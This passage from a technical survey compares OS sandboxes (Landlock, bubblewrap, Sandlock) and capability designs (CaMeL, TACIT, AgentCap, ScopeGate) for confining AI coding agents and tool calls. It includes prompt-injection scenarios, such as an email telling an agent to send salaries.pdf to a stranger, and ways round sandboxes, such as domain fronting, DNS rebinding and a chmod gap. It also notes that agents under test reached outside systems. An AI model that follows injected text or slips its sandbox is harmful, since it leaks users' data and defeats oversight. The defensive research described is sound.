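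Landlock's main weakness is that it controls only the operations its developers have covered so far. According to the 2026 documentation, it cannot yet restrict several calls that act on files, including `chmod`, which changes permission bits. `tidy` could not read Bob's mail, but if it knew the path, it could make the mail file readable by everyone on the machine. Landlock's TCP rules specify a port but not an address, so a program allowed to connect to port 443 can contact any web server that uses that port.

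Landlock's coverage has grown steadily. Linux 6.12 added restrictions on signals and one type of local socket, and Linux 6.15 added logs of blocked actions, according to the Landlock documentation. By June 2026 the documentation also described rules for UDP, the protocol that most name lookups use. Before that, a program with no permission to use TCP could still send data out over UDP. In July, Kharitonova (2026), in *landlock*, proposed restricting POSIX message queues, which belong to a group of names that Capsicum's first design covered. In October, Salaün added rules about which Linux namespaces a program may create or join, so a user can block one program's access to the kernel code behind namespaces without disabling namespaces for everyone.

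Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock restrictions the running kernel supports. His sample code continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. This keeps programs working on old systems, but a user cannot assume that a program with Landlock support is restricted.

### Opening a file late

The mechanisms differ most for a program that opens files after its restrictions begin:

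| Mechanism | References or subtraction | What happens when the program opens a file late |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | subtracts global names, then relies on references | it must use a directory it holds or ask a helper |
| WASI | hands out references from the start | it must use a directory the host passed in |
| seccomp, original mode | subtracts nearly all calls except those on open files | it cannot open the file |
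| seccomp filter | subtracts chosen calls | if the filter allows opening files, any file the user may open works |
| `pledge` | subtracts groups of calls | any file the user may open works if the group is allowed |
| `unveil` | subtracts paths | the usual name works if the path is on the list |
| Landlock | subtracts actions on directories and ports | the usual name works if a rule allows it |

Subtraction is easier to apply to existing programs. With Landlock, `tcpdump` could have read `/etc/resolv.conf` and contacted the name server after entering the sandbox if its programmer had added rules allowing both. The programmer would still have had to discover that `tcpdump` needed this access, but would not have had to replace the library.

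References are better for a program that serves several people, such as Bob's document converter. Landlock rules, like a namespace, would not stop Alice from making the converter overwrite its own usage record. Capsicum helps only if the converter accepts a descriptor from Alice for her output. If it still uses `openat` to look up a name she supplies, in a directory containing both her output and the usage record, she can still make it overwrite the record.

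## Operating-system sandboxes for AI agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor can all restrict the commands they run, using the mechanisms that already restrict ordinary programs.

### What an agent inherits

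Suppose Bob starts a coding agent from his shell. The language model normally runs on a company's servers. An ordinary process on Bob's machine sends it text, receives its requests to use tools and carries them out. This process has Bob's user ID, so without a sandbox it has access to:

- every file Bob's account can read or change, including the SSH keys that log him in to other machines
- his environment variables, which are settings that each process passes to the processes it starts, and which often include access tokens for services such as GitHub
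- every host his machine can reach, including other machines on his office network
- local services such as Docker

Any command the model requests runs as a child of this process and inherits its access, and so does any program that command starts. If the agent runs a repository's tests, the tests load libraries that strangers wrote, and any of those libraries could read Bob's SSH keys.

The same thing happens when Bob runs the tests himself. But Bob usually knows which command he is typing, while an agent may run commands that nobody has read. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that a single task may start programs dozens of times per minute. A web page or file that the agent reads can also influence which commands it runs.

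### The session, the tool or the call

Suppose Bob asks his agent to read a library's upgrade guide on `docs.example.org`, change his repository to match and run the tests. The three steps need different access:

| Step | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the guide | none | `docs.example.org` |
| Edit the repository | read and write the repository | none |
| Run the tests | read the repository and installed tools, write temporary files | none |

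The agent's own process also needs a connection to the company that runs the model, and Bob's login for it.

A sandbox around the whole session must allow all of this at once. A malicious library in the tests can't read Bob's mail, but it can read his repository and his login for the agent, and send them to any allowed host that accepts uploads. But the sandbox also has the advantage of covering the agent's file tools and any helper programs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this kind of boundary for unattended work.

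Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The web tool fetches the guide from outside the sandbox, so the tests can run without network access. Anthropic lists the built-in file and web tools and local MCP servers among the things the sandbox does not cover. The file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that hides `~/.ssh` from shell commands does not hide it from the tool that reads files. Local MCP servers, programs that give an agent additional tools, run with all of Bob's access. The rules are not fully separate, because if Bob has saved a rule that lets the web tool fetch pages from `docs.example.org`, Claude Code also lets sandboxed commands, including the tests, reach that host.

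Restricting each call separately fits the table best. Claude Code can do this for network access in its auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in Bob's place. The model lists the hosts a command needs, and an approved list applies only to that command. But calls still affect one another through the repository and the model. A test can change a file that a later command runs, and the text of the guide is still in context when the model chooses its edits. Some calls also need several kinds of access at once. For example, `npm install` downloads packages, writes them into the repository, and may run scripts that came with them.

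### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, the tool Bob used earlier to run `tidy`. When the model asks to run the tests, the sandbox applies these restrictions:

1. The tests can read most of the file system but can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories Bob has added.
2. Some paths inside those directories remain read-only, including Claude Code's settings, the editor's settings and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically.
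3. The tests run in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. A relay carries their traffic to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.
4. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to contact services on the same machine.

On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt.

The read-only paths in step 2 matter because programs outside the sandbox use those files later. If a test could write a git hook, Bob's next commit might run it with all his access. The code the agent is supposed to edit poses the same danger, since Bob will probably run it from his own terminal. OpenAI's *Permissions* therefore advises users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. The agent has permission to change only the repository, but its authority includes whatever Bob's later commands do with those changes.

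Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). It has since switched to bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback. Bubblewrap makes it easier to keep `.git` read-only inside a writable repository because it can mount that directory separately as read-only, whereas a Landlock rule that allows writing to a directory also allows writing to everything below it.

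Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly because existing open-source tools did not support `.cursorignore`, a list of files that the agent must not see (Haugland 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Cursor presents the repository through an extra file-system layer and replaces the ignored files with copies that Landlock makes inaccessible. Finding and replacing these files is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox, because a seccomp filter cannot see file names.

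The defaults differ mainly in what a command can read:

| Sandbox | Reading | Writing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | almost everything the user can read | working directory, temporary directory, added directories | no hosts until the user or a rule allows one |
| Codex, local commands | almost everything the user can read | workspace and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | off |
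| Sandlock | only listed paths | only listed paths | only listed destinations |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's sandbox is on in its default mode, while Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. Claude Code may also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Finding out what an agent can do therefore requires checking these settings as well as the table.

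Letting commands read almost everything avoids many failures, because development tools keep libraries and settings all over the disk, but it also lets commands read credentials. Anthropic warns that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to list them. Tests without network access can't send Bob's SSH key anywhere directly, but they can print it. The agent then sends the output to the model's provider and keeps it in the model's context, where an injected instruction might lead the agent to pass the key to a tool outside the sandbox. Codex users can prevent this by choosing a profile that blocks reading outside the workspace, except for the paths that common tools need.

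A program that uses the independent library nono explicitly lists the paths it may read, write or execute, then irreversibly restricts itself to them. The project describes this as "capability-based sandboxing", but nono uses Landlock and Seatbelt, so each grant is a rule about a path and not a reference that the program holds.

### Network proxies

Suppose Bob's tests download a sample file from `files.example.org`. Under Claude Code's sandbox, the download works like this:

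1. An environment variable tells the download tool to use the proxy, so the tool connects to it and asks for `files.example.org`.
2. The proxy looks for this name in its lists of allowed and denied hosts. If neither contains it, the command usually waits for a decision.
3. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of services on Bob's own machine.
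4. The proxy connects to the host and passes the encrypted data through without reading it.

Most database clients ignore the environment variable. They cannot connect even to an allowed host, because their network namespace has no other route out.

The proxy relies on the name the tool gives it. A malicious program can sometimes exploit this with domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy an allowed name but asks for a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work if the same provider serves both sites. The program may not need domain fronting if the proxy allows a large service. Anyone can have an account on `github.com`, so a program allowed to connect there might be able to upload Bob's files to an attacker's repository.

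The address check in step 3 can also fail, because a domain's owner can change the address it leads to between the check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's check reduces this risk without eliminating it. Codex's proxy is off by default, and if a user turns on network access for commands without the proxy, those commands can connect anywhere.

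Claude Code's proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. If Bob turns on masking for his GitHub token, commands see only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token in requests to `api.github.com`. To do this, it must decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), argues correctly that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it. The proxy works much like the forwarders that make capabilities revocable, since a command can use the token but cannot copy it. But a malicious command can still do anything on GitHub that the token allows, perhaps including making private code public.

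### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to run short commands from an agent on a developer's own machine, without administrator access or a container image. Sandlock makes each decision as early as it safely can.

Before a program starts, Sandlock loads into the kernel the rules that do not depend on what the program does. Landlock controls files, TCP ports and some communication between processes, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock does not cover. Unlike Salaün's sample code for Landlock, Sandlock does not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12.

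A separate process, the supervisor, handles decisions that depend on what the program does. Suppose the tests try to connect to a host, and Bob's rules allow only certain hosts:

1. The kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory and compares the copy with the allowed addresses.
3. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the copy and a duplicate of the program's socket.
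4. The paused call returns the result to the program.

A program cannot bypass Sandlock's check by changing its request afterward, as it could with earlier filters, because the kernel never rereads the program's version. Sandlock also prevents DNS rebinding by looking up each allowed host name once at the start and using only the resulting addresses. As a result, users cannot allow wildcard names such as `*.example.com`.

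A call that starts a new program is harder to check, because the kernel has to carry it out itself and will read the arguments again. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

An agent's developer can supply a function that the supervisor runs at these points. For example, `npm install` needs the network but the tests that follow it do not, so the function could remove network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names as a security boundary, because a malicious program can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool. The function is safer when it reduces access for everything that runs afterwards.

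Sandlock can also hold back a command's changes to files until the agent's developer or user accepts or discards them. This would let Bob inspect changes to his build scripts before they reach his repository. Sandlock cannot take back anything the command has already sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one computer with a laptop processor. It behaved as intended in all ten checks of its rules, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden host. Starting a command that prints a line of text took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 more than without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

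They also measured Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

These differences are within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. The supervisor did almost no work once the Redis server had started, so this test shows little about it. In a separate test where the supervisor handled every message, a small request and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker added no delay. The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for an agent that waits a second for a model's answer. Wang and Zheng ran `make`, `node`, `python3` and `pytest` successfully, but they have not yet tested a wide range of development tools. The results support their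 claim about startup better than any general claim that sandboxing an agent adds no overhead.

### Separate limits within a pipeline

An agent can leak private data if it can access that data, read untrusted text and communicate with the outside. Wang and Zheng argue that a single sandbox often cannot separate these abilities, because a legitimate step may need all three. Sandlock can instead run several commands in a pipeline, each with its own restrictions. In their example, the first command reads a private file and sends its contents to a second, which converts them to capital letters. The second command cannot open the file, so an attacker who takes it over gets only the data the first one sends.

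Bob's task could have three stages. The first fetches the guide and cannot read the repository. The second edits the repository without network access, and the third runs the tests and can write only temporary files. If a model chooses the edits, the agent's main process has to pass the model's replies to the second stage. Wang and Zheng assume this process is trustworthy, so the pipeline does not protect Bob from a mistake in it.

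They also acknowledge that Sandlock restricts what each stage can do but not what it sends to the next. If the guide tells the model to add a harmful library, that instruction can pass through the pipeline as ordinary text. The tests could not then use the library to send out Bob's code, but the library would still be in his repository. The developer also has to divide the task correctly, because Sandlock can enforce a division but cannot tell whether a stage needs the access it has.

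### Containers and virtual machines

A container runs a program in namespaces with its own packaged set of files, usually with limits on memory and processor time. Like a Landlock or bubblewrap sandbox, it depends on the host's kernel having no exploitable bugs. gVisor reduces this dependence by handling most system calls in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process. A virtual machine has its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the host.

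Wang and Zheng give these approximate startup times:

| Mechanism | Startup time | Kernel the program uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | the host's |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | the host's |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | its own |
| gVisor | 200 ms | a substitute kernel |
| Docker without administrator access | 300 ms | the host's |

The paper explains its measurement method only for Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation, so the middle rows are a rough guide. The differences matter most if each command gets a new sandbox. For a hundred commands, startup would take 30 seconds in total with Docker but less than a second with Sandlock. If the whole session runs in one container or virtual machine, Bob waits for it to start only once.

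Cursor's developers rejected containers on macOS because they can run only Linux programs, and rejected virtual machines because they started too slowly and used too much memory. With either one, someone also has to install the project's tools inside it and keep them up to date.

These drawbacks are easier to justify on a company's servers, where a program that escapes could reach other customers' data. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent workloads in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. Wang and Zheng likewise recommend small virtual machines over Sandlock for hostile programs from several customers. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines and keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside them. Codex's cloud version uses containers. Its setup phase can use the network and the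 user's secrets to install software. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, runs the agent without internet access.

### Strength and breadth

The strength of a sandbox is how hard it is for a program to do something the rules forbid, while its breadth is how much the rules allow. A virtual machine improves strength but has no effect on breadth. Suppose Bob's tests contain a malicious library, and he runs them in one of two ways:

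| Arrangement | Strength | What the library can do without breaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with Bob's home directory and full network access | high | send all of Bob's files to anyone |
| Landlock and seccomp, with only the repository and no network | lower, since a kernel bug could be enough | read and change the repository |

The second arrangement protects Bob's mail better unless the attacker knows a suitable kernel bug. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems, in several cases because people had misconfigured the test environments. OpenAI says that the network rules for its own use of Codex allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

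An operating-system sandbox can restrict access only by things it can identify, such as files and hosts. If Bob asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, the sandbox can allow access to the GitLab host, but it cannot distinguish a request to post a comment from a request to make a private project public. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar problem with browser agents, whose actions are clicks and keystrokes that mean little by themselves. The ceLLMate sandbox therefore checks the resulting web requests, using information from the website's developers about what each request does. Sandlock's proxy can also check a request's type, host and path, but it must decrypt encrypted traffic to do so. A rule based on these checks could let Bob allow only requests that post comments on one issue, although a comment could still contain private data.

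## Capabilities for AI tool calls and generated code

Bob keeps his calendar with an online service. His agent sends requests to the same host with the same access token whether it moves tomorrow's dentist appointment or deletes all his appointments for the year. As with comments on a GitLab issue, an operating-system sandbox can allow or block the host, but it cannot limit the agent to a particular calendar entry or to sending mail to a particular address.

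A sandbox also doesn't track where data goes after an agent reads it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file and then calls a cloud model. A reasonable sandbox permits both actions, but together they leak the file. Several newer designs therefore attach permissions to individual tool calls or pieces of data.

### MCP tools and OAuth scopes

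The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to services. If Bob's agent uses a mail server that supports MCP, sending a message works like this:

1. The agent's application asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the types of its arguments.
2. The application passes this list to the model.
3. The model asks for a call to `send_email` and supplies an address and a text.
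4. The application forwards the call, and the server carries it out with Bob's access to the mail service.

Knowing a tool's name gives no access, so the name is not a capability. Access comes from credentials that the application or server holds. MCP recommends that users consent to what tools do, but *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the protocol cannot enforce this and leaves access control to the application.

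For servers reached over the web, MCP has optional authorisation based on OAuth, a standard that lets Bob give an application access to his account without sharing his password. Bob approves one or more *scopes*, which are names for kinds of access, and the application receives a token for them. Google's `gmail.send` scope, for example, lets an application send mail to anyone as Bob but not read his mail. According to *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), MCP's rules tie a token to a particular server but do not cover the purpose of a call or where its arguments came from. The application attaches the same token to every call, so the model uses Bob's access without selecting it.

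The software that connects models to tools usually doesn't check whether the values in a call are allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can see, but none checks the values by default. In one test in a simulated shop, a compromised model called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain made the change because the argument had the right type.

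Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares the account with a list the merchant has approved. The list has to come from outside the model, since injected text that can change the call could otherwise change the list too. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and 29 unauthorised calls from another model that was told why each attempt had failed. An earlier version accepted NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount, because testing whether NaN exceeds the limit returns false.

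ScopeGate is essentially an access control list for argument values. It works well for payout accounts because a merchant knows them in advance, but it would be awkward for an assistant that has to answer whoever writes to Bob, since Bob can't list every sender beforehand.

### Labels on values in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its "capabilities" are labels on values, such as the text of an email, that record where the value came from and who may receive it. Such labels come from information-flow control, a field that dates from the 1970s. When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, the result keeps the sources of both and only the readers they share:

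sources(*x*, *y*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Bob and Carol may read the salary list, and Bob and Alice may read the meeting notes, then only Bob may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual rule for sending data: every recipient must be a permitted reader.

Suppose Bob tells his agent, "Send Alice the file she asks for in her last email." Alice's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has added an instruction to send `salaries.pdf` to `mallory@example.net`. CaMeL handles the task in these steps:

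1. A planning model sees Bob's request but not the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
mail = last_email_from("alice@example.org")
name = ask_reader("Which file does this ask for?", mail)
file = find_file(name)
send_email("alice@example.org", file)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, fetches the email and labels it with its source and readers.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a file name. The stranger's text may influence this answer, but it cannot add another call or change the address, because the program already fixes both.
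4. Suppose the second model returns `salaries.pdf`. The interpreter finds the file, whose permitted readers are Bob and Carol, and records that the email influenced the choice.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. Alice is not a permitted reader, so it refuses.

If the stranger had named a different file that Alice may read, she would have received the wrong file. CaMeL stops the email from redirecting the program, but it does not make the second model's answers correct. It also has difficulty with a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks", because the planner would have to read the email to know which steps to write.

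The interpreter creates the labels, and the generated program has no operation for changing them. Combining values makes the labels more restrictive. But a label does not give access to a tool, and the program can call `send_email` by name without holding a reference to it.

Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses similar labels. Its stricter combined policy allows a call to send data only if the recipients may read the data and nothing untrusted influenced the call. The more permissive policy requires only one of these conditions, so Bob could deliberately send Alice the salary list as long as no untrusted text had influenced the agent. Fides also blocks messages that contain untrusted links, since opening a link can send data to whoever wrote it.

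### Object references in Cloudflare and Endo

Cloudflare runs customers' programs, called Workers, on its own servers. A Worker reaches a database, a file store or another Worker through a *binding*, an object that Cloudflare places in the Worker's environment. The program calls the object's methods without receiving the password or key behind it. In 2025 Cloudflare began using bindings for AI agents. The agent's model writes a program that calls several tools, and the program runs in a new Worker with bindings to the chosen MCP servers and no general network access.

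Suppose Bob's application creates two bindings for the email task. `ALICE` has one method, which sends mail to Alice, and `REPORTS` contains the files Bob shares with her. The model can write:

`await env.ALICE.send(await env.REPORTS.get("q3.pdf"))`

Here, one model reads the email and writes the program, so the stranger may influence every part of it. The program can contain the text `mallory@example.net`, but it can't choose that address as the recipient because `send` takes no address. It can request `salaries.pdf` from `REPORTS`, but the file isn't there. The bindings limit what any plan can do, whereas CaMeL protects the plan from being changed by the email.

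The bindings are less useful if nobody knows in advance which file Alice wants. If Bob's application includes a binding to all his documents, the program can send Alice the salary list. CaMeL's label would prevent the program from sending her that file.

A Worker gets its bindings from the developer's configuration or from the Worker that starts it. Its JavaScript code cannot turn an address or a file name into a binding object, although a bug in the JavaScript engine could break this protection. A Worker can pass on a narrower version of a binding by wrapping it in an object with fewer methods. An ordinary Worker can also contact internet hosts directly with `fetch()`, so this protection requires turning off general network access.

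Endo, an open-source project based on Hardened JavaScript, gives agents object references on a user's computer. A background program keeps the references and lets each guest, such as an agent, give private names to the ones it holds. An agent that needs a folder can send Bob a request, and he answers by choosing one of his own references. The agent's code then runs with the references selected for it. An agent can narrow a reference by creating a forwarder, which it can pass to another program it already has a reference to.

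In both designs, the limit on the agent's access does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack, so a test of how often attacks succeed would mostly measure how well somebody had chosen the references. Endo's requests give an attacker one more opportunity, because injected text could make the agent ask Bob for a folder it doesn't need.

### Programs whose types track capabilities

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, combines object references with control over data. It has the agent write its actions in the programming language Scala. The compiler checks each piece of code before it runs and records in the code's types which capabilities each value can use. TACIT can run as an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without changes to their own code.

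To read a file, the agent's code requests access to a directory through TACIT's library. The library supplies a `FileSystem` object for the duration of a block of code. The code can obtain narrower references to files in that directory, but it cannot keep the object after the block ends. If it tries to return a function that would use the object later, the compiler rejects the program because the object appears in the function's type. Access ends with the block, without a forwarder or a separate request to revoke it.

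The agent's code also cannot forge references through unchecked type conversions or reflection (a program's ability to inspect and manipulate its own parts), because TACIT's "safe mode" forbids both. However, the code still requests the directory by giving its path as text, so the library must check whether that directory is allowed.

For private data, TACIT uses a container called `Classified`. Suppose Bob wants a summary of a confidential contract but doesn't trust the cloud model that runs his agent:

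1. The agent's code reads the contract and receives it inside a container.
2. The code may transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can count words but cannot write a file or contact a host.
3. To summarise the text, the code passes the container to a trusted model on Bob's side. The summary comes back in another container.
4. When the code prints the summary, Bob sees the text on his terminal, but the cloud model sees only `Classified(****)`.

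The agent can hold references to both the contract and a web server without being able to send the contract to that server. Ordinary object references would not prevent the agent from sending it.

Odersky and colleagues tested the container on a project with a directory of secrets. They ran 120 trials with injected instructions and 11 with malicious requests from the user on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. With the container, neither model revealed any secrets. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in two of the malicious trials and MiniMax in eight. MiniMax also revealed secrets in three of the injection trials, but Sonnet did so in none, so the malicious requests provide the strongest evidence for the container.

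Writing Scala did not noticeably reduce the agents' ability to complete tasks. On τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to fix, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs on τ²-bench needed another attempt. Compiling usually took less than a second, which was less time than the model took to write a correction.

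TACIT does not prevent leaks through timing. Its compiler also cannot check what an external command does after the agent starts it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting those commands and using an ordinary sandbox as well.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell in a similar way. Its library gives agent code a `Path` value that stands for a directory. The code can derive a `Path` for a file inside that directory, but it cannot create one from text such as `/etc/passwd`. A `Path` resembles a directory descriptor in Capsicum, which a program can also narrow and pass on. Zhou and colleagues add that a similar value could stand for something other than a directory, such as all the files on a git branch.

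Types can also restrict where data comes from. In another example by Zhou and colleagues, an agent may sort and select bibliography entries but write only those from a trusted database. The agent cannot invent an entry because it cannot construct a value of the type `Trusted`. *LACUNA* (2026), another Scala design, lets generated code call a tool only where the surrounding program has made the tool's capability available.

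### CaMeL and TACIT on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which simulated assistants complete tasks while injected text tries to misdirect them. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
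| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack messages | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system had one successful attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT had a lower completion rate in six of the eight comparisons, by more than 20 points in two of them, so Odersky and colleagues' description of the rates as comparable overstates TACIT's performance. CaMeL's 1.4% completion rate on travel tasks shows that a design can also work badly with a particular model. Zhou and colleagues report that their Haskell system completed more tasks than CaMeL across several models and kinds of attack.

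TACIT's one failure on AgentDojo shows a problem with how the benchmark counts attacks. The attacker had put an advertisement for hotel B into the reviews of hotel A. The agent correctly booked hotel A, but it quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), AgentDojo can also count an attack as successful when the agent attempts a harmful call that a defence then blocks. Attack rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers count the same events.

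Odersky and colleagues also object that CaMeL can no longer track a value once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. Within a single request, CaMeL's planner doesn't read the untrusted values, so this matters mainly when a later request includes earlier results. TACIT keeps classified values in their containers from one request to the next.

### Signed tokens for each call

AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, works with ordinary MCP tools and does not require the agent to write programs. Suppose Bob asks his agent to pay his landlord, and a transaction record contains an injected instruction to pay somebody else:

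1. The model proposes a payment and declares its purpose, such as `pay_bill`.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request. Among other things, it checks whether the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as Bob's request. A recipient that appears only in the transaction record fails.
3. If the payment passes, the engine signs a token for it. In the sample banking policy, the token is valid for one call within 30 seconds.
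4. A gateway checks the signature, expiry time, remaining number of calls and the identity of the agent, then forwards the payment.

The signature prevents forgery. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session and limit it to fewer calls, a shorter lifetime or less further delegation, but it cannot change the action or resource. An agent with a token for bank transfers therefore cannot derive one that permits transfers only to the landlord. With a macaroon, the agent could add that condition itself.

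The published list of token fields also omits the recipient. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, so the protection holds only if the trusted software around the agent forwards the same payment that the engine checked.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
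|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 points. Issuing a token took about 0.07 milliseconds and checking it about 0.08, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. Each figure for attacks and tasks comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

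Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something, which AgentCap does not control. Others used an argument that the policy left unprotected, or data from a field that nobody had labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the tool descriptions and user tasks before running the attacks. Their results show what AgentCap can do when the people writing its policy know the tasks well, which is easier to arrange in a benchmark than in daily work.

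AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after a refused call. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and one refusal reduces it to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. Under the published formula, the agent would need 79 normal results in a row before it could make another payment. A single injected request could therefore stop Bob from paying his landlord, even though no money was stolen.

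### Permission records in Agent libOS

Zhang's Agent libOS manages long-running agents that write new tools and start other agents, and it treats each agent as a process. The *host*, the trusted software that runs the system, gives processes capability records. Each record lists a resource, the permitted actions and any conditions, such as an expiry time. The records stay in a database outside the model's control. A process can give another process a record with the same access or less. Writing a new tool gives an agent no additional access.

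When an agent asks to read a file by name, the system looks for a matching record. The system also checks the limits of the current task, the agent's budget and any approval the action needs. If there is no matching record, approval does not make up for it.

Data labels provide a separate check. An agent with permission to push to a git repository still cannot push a secret there if the repository is not cleared to receive it. For some destinations, Bob can approve one delivery of exactly that data. The approval does not change the data's label, so a second delivery needs another approval.

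If the system crashes, it may be unclear whether an agent has used a single-use permission. For example, if the crash comes after the system asks a mail service to send a message but before it records the result, the message may or may not have been sent. Agent libOS treats the permission as used and does not automatically resend the message, unless it can establish that the first attempt never started.

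In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised actions and refused none that it should have allowed, out of 119 in each case. A simple wrapper around the same tools allowed 20 unauthorised actions out of 29. When Zhang switched off the rule that limits a child's access, one unauthorised action got through. Real agents, all using one model configuration, also completed 12 longer workflows safely. The scripted tests check whether the system enforces its rules, but they are weak evidence about how agents would behave with rules written for other work. Zhang makes no claim about how much the system slows agents.

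### The seven properties

The seven properties that separate the older access control models also separate these designs:

| Property | CaMeL | AgentCap | Agent libOS | TACIT | Cloudflare bindings | Endo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource conveys authority | no | no | no | mostly | yes | yes |
| B. Subjects can create subjects | no | unspecified | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C. Subjects manage their own authorities | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
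| D. A subject selects which authority to use | no | yes | no | yes | yes, without `fetch()` | yes |
| E. Resources are also subjects | no | no | some | yes | some | yes |
| F. Authority passes only to subjects within reach | does not apply | yes | unspecified | partly | yes | yes |
| G. New resources can come into existence | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

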